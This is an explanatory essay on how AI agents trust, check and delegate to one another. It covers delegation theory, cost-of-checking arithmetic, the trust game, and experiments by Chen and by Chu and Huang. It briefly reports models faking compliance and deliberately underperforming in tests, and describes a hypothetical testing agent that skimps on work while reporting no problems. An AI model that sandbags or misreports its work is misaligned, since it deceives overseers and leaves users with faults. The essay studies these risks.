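# Trust and delegation among AI agents under competition, manipulation and institutional accountability

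## What it means for one AI agent to trust and delegate to another

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software. These agents have begun to pass work to one another. Suppose a shop owner asks her agent for a new booking page. Her agent is not good at programming, so it hires a coding agent run by another company. The coding agent writes the page and hires a third company's agent to test it. The testing agent reports no problems, and the coding agent delivers the page with that report attached. The shop owner's agent now has to decide whether to publish the page or spend time and money checking it first.

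The agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that receives it is the delegate (some papers write "delegatee" or "subagent"). The coding agent is both, and the whole sequence is a delegation chain. The shop owner is a principal, a person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Economists use the same word for anyone who delegates, which causes some confusion. The companies behind the coding and testing agents are also principals, and they want things the shop owner doesn't especially want, such as quick acceptance of the work and low computing costs. Most experiments on trust among AI agents leave out these differences and put the agents on one team with one goal. It is unclear how far their findings apply to agents with different principals, which matters in practice.

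### Delegating a task and calling a tool

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) gave computer science an early theory of delegation, based on plans. Under the definition in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), agent A delegates to agent B when A needs or likes some action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. In "weak" delegation, B may not even know that A is relying on it. The coding agent delegates weakly, for example, when it uses a public code library and counts on volunteers to keep repairing it. "Strict" delegation adds an agreement in which A asks, B accepts, both know this, and B becomes obliged to A to do the task.

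A does not give B any authority in either definition. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* describes his notion as broader than the "institutional" one, in which the delegator also empowers the delegate and passes on resources and some of its own responsibility. The institutional notion fits the hired coding agent, because that agent holds a password to the shop's website and owes somebody a working page.

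*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, takes the institutional notion further. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and includes mechanisms for establishing trust between the parties. This definition describes delegation done well. Many systems hand over a task and a password without settling the rest, which is roughly Tomašev and colleagues' criticism of current practice. At its core, delegation is the transfer of a task together with the authority to carry it out and responsibility for doing so. The delegator still keeps its own responsibility. In the DeepMind framework, an agent is accountable for everything it has accepted and cannot blame its subcontractors,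 though legal responsibility is a separate matter.

Calling a tool differs from delegating to an agent because a delegate has discretion that a tool lacks. When the testing agent runs a program that loads the page and times it, the program does exactly what the instruction specifies, and Tomašev and colleagues treat that sort of outsourcing as the work of a subroutine. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish "close" delegation, where the delegate only executes a fully specified action, from "open" delegation, where the delegator names a result and the delegate decides how to achieve it. "Make sure customers can book" is open delegation because the testing agent has to choose which browsers to try, how many bookings to attempt at once, and what counts as a failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong for users, attributes the wide discretion of current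 agents to vague, ordinary-language instructions like this one.

A delegator cannot always specify a task fully by writing a longer instruction. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that it often leaves details to the other agent because it lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need. This lack of knowledge also makes the result hard to judge afterwards.

Discretion can cause problems even when everyone means well. A delegate may do more than the delegator asked, reach the result another way, or drop the task to protect an interest the delegator overlooked. For example, a coding agent may refuse to launch the page because it would expose customers' phone numbers. Falcone and Castelfranchi analyse the conflicts that follow, but only those that arise from a wish to help. They expressly exclude delegates with goals of their own, so their analysis leaves out much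 of what could go wrong between the shop owner and the two companies.

Their paper also lists who might check the work: the delegator, the delegate itself, a third agent, or nobody. In the booking example, a third agent checks the work and reports to the shop owner's agent, but the coding agent chose that third agent and pays it.

### Trust and its neighbours

The usual definition of trust comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust requires a stake. Trust is also the willingness to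 take a risk, rather than the act of taking it. The shop owner's agent might be willing to launch the page unchecked but still run a check because its owner's rules require one.

Tomašev and colleagues define trust differently, as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegate can do the task within its explicit constraints and implicit intent. A degree of belief doesn't account for the stakes. An agent could be 95% sure of the same coding agent whether a page books haircuts or chemotherapy, yet sensibly be willing to launch only the haircut page unchecked. A few lines later they come closer to Mayer and colleagues, describing trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets according to context, and reputation as the public record of the delegate's past reliability. For agents that may face an opponent, willingness seems more useful to track than belief, because an opponent exploits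 the delegator's exposure more than its belief.

Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so their account may not seem to fit software. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) don't settle that question. They argue in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* that delegating a task to an AI agent, conscious or not, means voluntarily taking a risk based on beliefs about what it will do. The delegator in this description could also be an AI agent.

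**Reliance** is depending on another, willingly or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a test from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which people can betray someone who trusted them but can only disappoint someone who merely relied on them. On her view, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them without trusting them. For example, a coding agent may have only one testing agent available on its platform and rerun every test itself. It relies on the tester for a first pass but doesn't trust it. Philosophers still disagree about where the line falls, according to the encyclopedia, and "betrayal" by a program is an awkward notion. It is easier to observe how much risk a delegator accepts without being forced to.

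**Trustworthiness** is a property of the delegate, so a newly released testing agent that never misses a fault is trustworthy even though nobody yet has grounds to trust it. Colquitt and Rodell's *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* follows Mayer and colleagues in dividing trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Researchers studying AI delegates have mostly looked at ability and reliability, assuming that AI systems have no intentions towards anyone. Yan and colleagues think this assumption is out of date. Even if it holds, benevolence still matters, because the company that owns and configured the testing agent has intentions.

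Being able to predict what an agent will do is also not enough to trust it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict what he will do, so no one risks bringing him bad news. A testing agent that passes every page it sees is just as predictable, and no careful delegator would rely on its verdict to launch anything.

**Permission** is what the surrounding system lets a delegate do. The shop owner's agent might allow the coding agent to change only the booking page, and only until midnight. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation to agents on the transfer of duties in contract law, lists such limits, including conditions, expiry times, a maximum number of further delegations and a requirement that several principals approve. Tomašev and colleagues add that a delegate which passes on part of its task should pass on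 only the permissions that part needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a common failure it calls "authority drift", in which the permission that reaches a tool is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the authority at the start of the task.

Permission and trust can each exist without the other. The testing agent may still have a password to the customer database because somebody forgot to revoke it, even though nobody would now trust the agent with that database. The shop owner may trust the coding agent completely but give it no access to the payroll, because a booking page doesn't need it.

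### When a check is worth its cost

Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches the delegate's true capabilities. To decide whether to check a piece of work, though, a delegator also needs to know what a failure would cost and what the check would cost. The simplest case is a delegate whose work is sound with a fixed probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss from accepting faulty work and *c* the price of a check, and suppose for now that a check finds every fault and that a fault, once found, costs nothing to put right. Accepting the work unchecked then costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and checking costs *c*. So the delegator should check when

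(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a failure loses the delegator 10 units and a check uses 1. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent fails more than 10% of the time. Accepting unchecked work from an agent that is right 95% of the time loses 0.5 units on average, which is less than the check uses. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, the average loss is 2, so checking saves 1. If a failure loses 100 units instead, the threshold failure rate falls to 1%, and the 95% agent needs checking too. Narrow permissions that cap the loss at 5 units raise the threshold to 20%.

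Real checks miss some faults. A check that finds half the faults removes only half of the expected loss, so if a failure loses 10 and the check costs 1, the check is worth running only when the failure rate exceeds 20%. The effort of checking also varies enormously between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formally verified code among the tasks that take the least effort to check, and open-ended research among those that take the most. For open-ended research, a delegator must either find a delegate it can trust a great deal or oversee the work laboriously.

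In a chain, *p* has to describe the work that arrives at the end. Suppose the coding agent gets one page in five wrong, and the testing agent catches three quarters of the bad pages, which the coding agent then repairs. Only 5% of pages reach the shop owner's agent with a fault, and it should accept them without checking. If the testing agent catches just a quarter, 15% arrive faulty and the shop owner's agent should check them. The coding agent is equally competent in both cases, and the difference comes from a tester that the shop owner's agent did not choose and perhaps cannot see. Tomašev and colleagues propose a chain of signed reports, in which the coding agent checks the tester and vouches for it, and the shop owner's agent examines how well the coding agent does its checking. The shop owner's agent still has to decide how far to trust another agent's work, but that work is now the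 coding agent's checking.

Researchers can also use the rule to measure trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) infers a language model's trust in a partner from how much less the model pays to check that partner once the partner has built up a track record.

The delegator's decisions can affect *p*, which the analysis so far has treated as a fixed property of the delegate. A delegate with something to gain may work carefully only when it expects a check.

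### The trust game

Economists have a standard experiment for studying reliance on someone who can choose to let you down. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave two strangers $10 each. The first player may send any part of that money to the second, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The second player then decides how much, if any, to return. If the first sends *x* and the second returns *y*, the first ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and the second with 10 + 3*x* − *y*.

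Say the first player sends all 10 and the second receives 30. If the second returns 15, they finish with 15 and 25, and both are better off than when they started. If he keeps everything, they finish with 0 and 40.

If both players are purely self-interested, the second player returns nothing, whatever he received. Each dollar he returns is a dollar he loses, he will never meet the first player again, no contract binds him and nobody can punish him. The first player can predict this. Sending *x* would leave her with 10 − *x*, so she sends nothing. Both go home with $10 and miss out on the up to $20 that the experimenters would have added.

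A less certain first player might think that the second will return 15 with probability *q* and otherwise keep everything. If she cares only about her average takings, she should send her 10 when 15*q* is greater than 10, or *q* is above two thirds. This rule is much like the checking rule, except that *q* depends on what the second player chooses to do once he has the money, so more skill would not raise it as it would raise *p*.

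People don't play as the theory predicts. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a student handbook's account of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent something, $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or less and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average the first players lost about 50 cents by trusting. When the experimenters showed a fresh group the earlier results, first players sent hardly more, but second players returned more, and first players gained $1.10 on average.

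Because the amount sent is tripled, the first player breaks even when the second returns a third of what he receives. Yan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trust games between people that puts the average share returned at 0.372, so strangers are, on average, just trustworthy enough for sending to be profitable. These figures come from people, many of them students, and don't show that a language model instructed to maximise its owner's profit would return anything. Berg and colleagues also deliberately excluded repeated meetings, contracts and penalties, each of which can change the second player's incentives.

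### Four conditions outside the cooperative case

According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though models in controlled tests have already faked compliance and deliberately underperformed. They expect this to change entirely in economies where agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives the other side doesn't know. Four conditions that cooperative experiments mostly leave out then become important.

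Competition exists when the agents, or the principals behind them, can gain at one another's expense. It is rarely total. The shop owner and the coding company both want a page to exist but disagree about its price and how much care goes into it, so their setting is mixed-motive. Manipulation is deliberate interference with how another agent forms its beliefs or chooses its actions, as opposed to honest error or open competition. Vulnerability is unequal when one party has more to lose, sees less or is less able to retaliate than the other, as when a small shop deals with a large supplier of agents. Accountability is a standing arrangement under which an identified party must explain what happened and bear consequences for it.

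More trust between agents can harm the people they serve. A coding agent and a testing agent that have done a hundred jobs together may come to check each other very little, which saves both their companies money but leaves the shop owner with the faults they miss. Her own agent can also harm her by trusting the coding agent. If it reveals how much she is willing to pay, the price will probably go up.

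## How AI agents trust partners who share their goal

To apply the checking rule from the previous section, a delegator needs to know the probability that a delegate's work is sound. Delegators rarely know this, so they have to estimate it from earlier jobs and then decide how much checking the estimate justifies. Researchers have mostly studied how language models do this in cooperative games, where no player gains by misleading a teammate, so any misplaced trust comes from mistakes or poor judgement.

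### Chen's escape room

Chen's experiment, published in June 2026, puts four agents in a locked room. The password has four parts, each the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Each agent receives one puzzle and knows only that answer. For the other three puzzles, it sees a public record of which agents back an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, every surviving agent does one of three things:

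- It can pass.
- It can verify, which means paying one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it. If its answer matches the one on record, it joins the list of backers. If not, it opens a rival record for the same puzzle.
- It can volunteer a complete password, choosing which record to rely on for each part.

A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one surviving agent dies at random.

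Each agent starts with four coins. An agent that escapes alive scores the coins it still has, and a dead agent scores nothing. The volunteer gets no bonus. The agents share a goal, but each bears its own losses, so each would rather have a teammate pay for the checks and risk a wrong password.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script that makes it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. The agents play a series of games and carry a running summary from one to the next, so they can learn how reliable D is. Chen compares them with copies of the same model that start every game without a summary. If the agents with summaries check less than the copies do, Chen counts the difference as trust.

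Agents are never told when D makes an error. They can only infer one when a teammate checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

### Four models of six learned to check less

When D was right every time, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked roughly 60–85% less than their memoryless copies. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed little or no reduction.

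Checking less was the right response. Suppose an agent has four coins, is about to volunteer, and doubts only D's part of the password. If D is right with probability *p*, relying on D without checking leaves the agent with 4*p* coins on average, while checking leaves it with three. Checking is therefore better only if D is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and a partner's perfect record gives no reason to expect that.

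Chen found no reduction in GPT-5.4 mini's checking, but that doesn't show the model was suspicious. Its agents ended these games with an average of 3.44 of their four coins, so they can't have spent more than 0.56 coins each on checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that formed trust by Chen's measure, spent about 0.73. GPT-5.4 mini probably checked very little from the start, and Chen's measure can't detect trust that a model already places in strangers because it only tracks change. Chen also ran only five series of games per model in this condition, so a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed.

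### Suspicion after a failure

In other series of 11 games, Chen made D fail once, twice or three times and answer correctly in the rest. The agents checked more after these failures, and trust came back more slowly than it had first formed. A single failure in the first game didn't destroy trust completely, since Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 still checked less afterwards than their memoryless copies.

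GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their extra checks at D's puzzle. Chen found no clear sign of this in the two Claude models and describes them as becoming warier of the whole team. With a reliable D, the three Claude Opus 4.6 agents together made 1.33 checks per game, about 0.16 on D and 1.17 on one another. After a single failure by D, they made 2.11, about 0.52 on D and 1.59 on one another. The agents therefore checked teammates who had done nothing wrong about a third more often.

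This spillover, which Chen likens to collective punishment, is partly reasonable given what the agents can see. When a volunteer dies, they learn that some part of the password was wrong, but not which part. More evidence helped them identify the culprit. When D failed in both of the first two games, Claude Opus 4.6 put over half of its checks on D and made slightly fewer checks on the other teammates than in the games without failures.

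Chen also reports that failures close together keep agents suspicious far longer than the same number spread apart. In the games D got right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D when D's two failures came in games 1 and 2, against 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%. When the failures came in games 4 and 5, Sonnet's share was 39%, still above its figure for spread failures, but Opus's was 27%, below its own. The pattern therefore holds in three of the four comparisons, and each figure is based on at most ten series.

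An agent that only counted failures would treat all these records alike from the sixth game on. But reacting more strongly to a cluster can make sense, because two failures in a row suggest that something has broken and may stay broken, as after a faulty software update, while two isolated failures look more like ordinary error. The extra checks in Chen's game were wasted only because the script returned D to perfect accuracy, which the agents could not have known.

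### Why the model that checked most did worst

The table's columns for checks, deaths and survival combine all series in which D failed. The last two columns give the average coins per agent when D was always right and when D failed in the first two games.

| Model | Checks per game | Deaths because nobody volunteered | Agents surviving | Coins, D always right | Coins, D fails twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
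| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 68% | 84.4% | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 75% | 83.6% | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 82% | 83.4% | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.91 | 78% | 74.5% | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 83% | 74.0% | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 99% | 43.8% | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered about half as often. Of its deaths, 99% came in rounds when nobody volunteered, and wrong passwords caused the other 1%.

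The rules of the game explain much of this. An agent can't verify and volunteer in the same round, so if all of them spend a round verifying, one of them dies. With four agents alive, each has a one-in-four chance of dying. For an agent holding four coins, that risk costs one coin on average, on top of the coin it pays to verify. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost eliminated wrong passwords, but in doing so caused far more deaths from delay.

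Chen concludes that making agents check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy when delay itself does damage, as in a race or an escalating incident. The experiment supports this for cases like the escape room, where a wrong password kills only the volunteer. If a wrong password killed the whole team, more checking would be worthwhile.

The last two columns also show that the ranking changes with D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied for first when D was reliable but came fifth after two early failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth to second. Chen infers that no single trust policy is best everywhere and that operators should choose a model according to the failures they expect. However, GPT-5.1 came first under every schedule, so it was the best choice in this game.

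### What another check is worth

Chen's game shows that some models learn to check less, but it doesn't show whether they check the right amount. In October, Chu and Huang published *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a benchmark with a correct answer for each decision. Its 324 scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as resolving conflicting advice or allocating reviewers. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in sequence about whether to rely on a partner, check it, help it or replace it. The prompt gives the partner's chances of success, the costs, and what the model will find out after each choice. Chu and Huang can therefore work backwards from the last decision to compute which choices have the lowest expected total cost.

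In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, the first and last of type X and the middle one of type Y. The partner is either good or bad at each type, independently of the other. It has a 70% chance of being good at X. A partner that is good at X succeeds at those jobs 90% of the time, and one that is bad succeeds 30% of the time. Instead of delegating, the model can pay for a backup that always succeeds, but it then learns nothing about the partner. For the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change redraws the partner's skill at X, with good and bad equally likely.

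If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The possible software change brings this back down to 0.725. The chance of success at the last job is then

0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735,

so delegating it costs 0.265 × 12 = 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance of success at the last one is only 0.51. Delegating then costs 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup.

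The outcome of the first job is useful because it determines the choice on the last. A model that used the backup for the first job learns nothing about the partner, so it would use the backup again for 3.50, because delegating would cost 3.94 on average. A model that has seen the first outcome would delegate after a success, at an average cost of 3.18, and use the backup after a failure, at 3.50. The first job succeeds 72% of the time, so this model's average cost on the last job is 3.27. Seeing the outcome therefore saves 0.23, and the model should pay no more than that to see it.

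This saving is the **value of information**, the expected cost of the best decision without the information minus the expected cost with it. The value is zero whenever every possible result would lead to the same choice. For example, the model learns something about its partner from the outcome of job Y, but this has no value for the last decision because the partner's skill at Y doesn't help predict its skill at X.

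A test can also be useful but cost more than it saves. In another scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test reduces the team's later losses by 0.046 on average, so buying it results in a net loss of about 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol declined the test, and the other six models bought it.

The table gives Chu and Huang's main results. A scenario counts as fully correct if all three decisions were optimal.

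| Model | Scenarios fully correct | Needless tests bought, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Paid more now to learn, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

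The totals for Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash partly reflect how they formatted their replies. If the scoring program couldn't read a reply, the reply counted as an error and the scenario ended, which eliminated 98 later decisions for Qwen and 82 for DeepSeek.

The results of the 108 needless tests were not worth the fee, and 61 of the tests would have been worthless even if they were free. The models usually chose sensibly what to test. Because one of two partners might soon be replaced, in 107 cases they tested the one that would stay, so that what they learned would remain true.

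The last column of the table covers scenarios in which ordinary work also provides evidence. In one, a model can follow a single adviser's route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, so the model learns less about either adviser. Over all three decisions, however, the single route costs 8.681 and the double reservation costs 9.282. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios.

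Seven of these scenarios have a matching version in which the model can pay for an explicit audit to learn about its partner. Claude Sonnet 5 made the right first choice in all seven when the evidence came from an audit and in none when it came from the work itself. The model thus buys too many tests and overlooks evidence from the work. Chu and Huang conclude that the number of checks a model makes is a poor guide to whether its trust is calibrated.

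Their paired histories give another reason for caution about Chen's measure. In each pair, the model sees two versions of a past collaboration and makes one decision after each. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice in both halves of only 31. For example, after a partner succeeded, it chose a costly performance contract when the default one would do, and after a failure, it paid for a guaranteed contract when the performance contract was enough. It responded to the evidence but was too cautious both times. Similarly, a large drop in checking, like the one Chen observed, shows that a model responds to evidence, but not that it ends up checking the right amount.

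Better estimates of reliability may not fix the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four wrong decisions but changed three correct ones to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and changed five correct ones to wrong.

Chu and Huang ran each benchmark scenario only once per model, and three decisions leave little time for a reputation to develop. The prompts also state the odds, which real delegators have to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a model can calculate almost perfectly whether to rely on a partner when it is given the numbers.

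### Finding a reliable partner

Models can often tell from a track record which peers are reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. On GPQA, a harder science test, the strongest models scored over 85%, while two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%, where guessing would score 25%.

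Those models received ready-made records, but an agent choosing its own delegates has to build the record by trying them, and models seem to be much worse at this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent send 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent saw their results so far. Over 30 repetitions, agents running on GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it.

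Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on always picks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better peer fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The agent then never returns to the better peer, whose success rate stays at zero, because the worse peer already has one success and its rate can never fall to zero. Standard algorithms avoid this by adding a bonus to the score of a peer that the agent has seldom tried. In Chen's escape room the problem can't arise, because the agents don't choose their teammates.

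Choosing better partners may not improve the final result either. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. (This is Jeffrey Chu, not the Mengdi Chu of the benchmark.) A statistical rule chose whom each agent consulted, and in one condition it kept its records from 40 earlier questions. Keeping the records raised the share of consultations that went to another agent with a useful passage by 4.9 percentage points for one model and 4.1 for another. The final answer scores changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, and both 95% intervals included zero. With 12 repetitions per model, the experiment could have missed a small gain. Agents also need the separate skill of making good use of what a reliable partner tells them.

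### Whether these experiments measure trust

Researchers have measured trust between language models in several ways, and the results don't agree. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: an 18-question trust questionnaire designed for people in close relationships; investment games like the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000; and a test of whether a partner could persuade a model to change its answer to a disputed question.

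Before each test, the researchers tried to build trust in one of 24 ways. In some, the partner made small talk for three turns. Others inserted a prewritten friendly conversation or told the model that its partner was, for example, a long-time collaborator. Small talk alone raised the share of changed answers on one set of disputed questions by 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points, although the arguments stayed the same. In the $1,000 games, small talk changed investment by anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of about 4.

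Buyl and colleagues found that methods that raised one measure generally raised others from the same kind of test. The correlation between the two sets of persuasion questions, for example, was 0.88. Between different kinds of test, the correlations were mostly close to zero or negative. Methods that made a model say it trusted its partner more tended to lower its investment in the $1,000 games, with a correlation of −0.54. A model's stated trust in its partner therefore poorly predicts how it will act.

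These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a model with high scores on one measure has low scores on another. Buyl and colleagues collected their data in July 2025 from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. The persuasion test is the furthest from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because a model risks nothing by changing its answer to a disputed question.

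Chen's measure does include a stake, since an agent that wrongly relies on a teammate can die. But there are other possible explanations for a drop in checking, and Chen's design deals with some of them:

- **The model may simply be thrifty.** Comparing it with its own memoryless copy removes any constant tendency to save coins.
- **Technical faults may look like restraint.** A model whose provider returns an error doesn't check anyone. Chen screened the runs for error messages and for unusually high rates of default passes, and excluded those that failed.
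- **The model may have no inner state that deserves the name of trust.** Chen makes no claim about inner states and defines trust as observable restraint in checking.

A harder objection is that agents with memory may check less because they have learned that arithmetic puzzles rarely go wrong, whoever solves them. The results under the failure schedules partly answer this. The agents had just as much chance to learn the game in those series, yet Claude Opus 4.6 made between 2.11 and 2.59 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose total hardly changed under four of the five failure schedules, although it directed more of its checks at D under three of them. The measure captures something about how an agent treats a particular partner, but some of the 60–85% reduction may come from familiarity with the task.

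### Chen's proposals for oversight

Chen argues that developers could measure trust before releasing a model, because the test needs only ordinary access to the model, a copy of it without memory, and a partner with a controlled record. Developers could report how much the model reduces its checking for a reliable partner, whom it suspects after a failure, and how quickly its trust recovers. Companies running teams of agents could log which agents check which others and look for suspicion that outlasts a fault. For example, a burst of errors during an outage might leave agents repeating one another's work for weeks.

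In another proposal, Chen recommends that companies test how small models delegate before using them to save money on part of a job, because the models may waste the savings on unnecessary checks and delays. The evidence for a general difference between large and small models is thin, since it comes from two small models, and GPT-5.4 mini earned more coins with a reliable partner than either Claude model did.

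Chen presents these ideas as implications of the experiment rather than tested policies, and limits the findings to the six model versions it used. The developers of those models have since released newer versions. Chu and Huang's results suggest that a later release needs its own test, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was fully correct in 96.9% of scenarios and GPT-6 Luna in 74.7%.

### What these experiments assume

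Chen's agents all want to escape, and agent D gains nothing when its wrong answer kills a teammate. In Chu and Huang's benchmark, the partner fails at random, with stated probabilities. A good record is strong evidence of reliability in these settings because the partner has no reason to behave well on small jobs in order to betray its teammate on a large one.

The partners also mostly don't react to being checked. D follows its script whether its teammates check every answer or none, so checking can't make it more careful or resentful. In a few of Chu and Huang's scenarios the partner does react, for example when a contract gets it to work harder, but the prompt sets that reaction as a rule and the partner doesn't choose it in its own interest.

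Agents also receive unaltered information in these games. The escape room's public records accurately show who backs each answer, and an agent that pays for a check sees the real puzzle. No agent can forge a teammate's endorsement, tamper with the running summary or insert an instruction into a puzzle.

Finally, the agents can't report D to anyone outside the game, demand compensation or have it removed, and no company is held liable for the deaths it causes. Checking is their only protection against a bad partner, so these experiments isolate trust well but don't show how agents would behave where other protections exist.

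## Delegating to an agent with interests of its own

The testing agent in the booking example earns a fixed fee per report, and its company pays for the computing. If the agent tries two browsers instead of twenty and still reports no problems, the company keeps the money it saved on computing. The page may well work anyway, and the report doesn't show how much testing the agent did.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the principal is the delegator and the agent is the delegate. It arises when the two want different things and the delegate knows something the delegator doesn't. The delegate may know what it did, such as how many browsers it tried, which economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. Or it may know something about itself before it takes the job, for example that it has never handled a payment form. This is hidden information, which leads to adverse selection.

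### Failing and choosing to fail

A testing agent may miss a broken payment form because it doesn't understand payment forms, or because it skipped them to save computing. Expecting a check would prevent only the second kind of failure. Both kinds produce the same wrong report, so the delegator can't tell them apart from one failure, but it can by varying how often it checks. If failures drop from 10% to 2% once the delegator announces that it will check every report, the agent could have avoided most of them.

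A delegate that lacks the ability to do a task needs to be replaced or given better instructions, but a capable one that saves effort needs an incentive to do the work. Saving effort can be a "choice" even if the software doesn't deliberate, because the company may have configured its agent to stop after two browsers, and may reconfigure it once refunds cost more than the computing.

### Paying for results

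Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) analysed the case in which the delegate chooses an action and the delegator sees only the result, which also depends on chance. One of its examples is a machine repairman. The owner can see when the machine next breaks down, but it may break early after a careful repair or late after a careless one. If she could watch the repair, she could refuse to pay for careless work. Full observation is usually impossible or far too expensive, so she has to tie the repairman's pay to the result or to some imperfect sign of effort.

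Holmström proved that any further information about the delegate's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the more exact condition that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it reveals something about what the delegate did that the result doesn't already reveal. An incomplete server log of the browsers that opened the booking page meets this condition, but the length of the testing agent's report doesn't if the agent can pad it without effort.

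Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, work through an example with three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the delegate | Chance of a result worth 1 | Chance of a result worth 7 | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Careful | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

A fixed fee gives the delegate no reason to make an effort, because it receives the fee either way. If the delegator could see the effort, it would pay 2 for careful work and keep 4. Because it can't, its best contract pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing for any other result. Careful work then earns the delegate 2.5 on average, or 0.5 after costs. Ordinary work earns 1.5 on average, which also leaves 0.5. Dütting and colleagues assume that an indifferent delegate does what the delegator prefers, which here is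 careful work. The delegator keeps 3.5 on average, 0.5 less per job than if it could see the effort.

This contract depends on knowing the probabilities exactly, and Dütting and colleagues warn that small errors in them can make such contracts fail. Paying the agent a fixed share of the proceeds is more robust. In the example, the best share leaves the delegator with 3.

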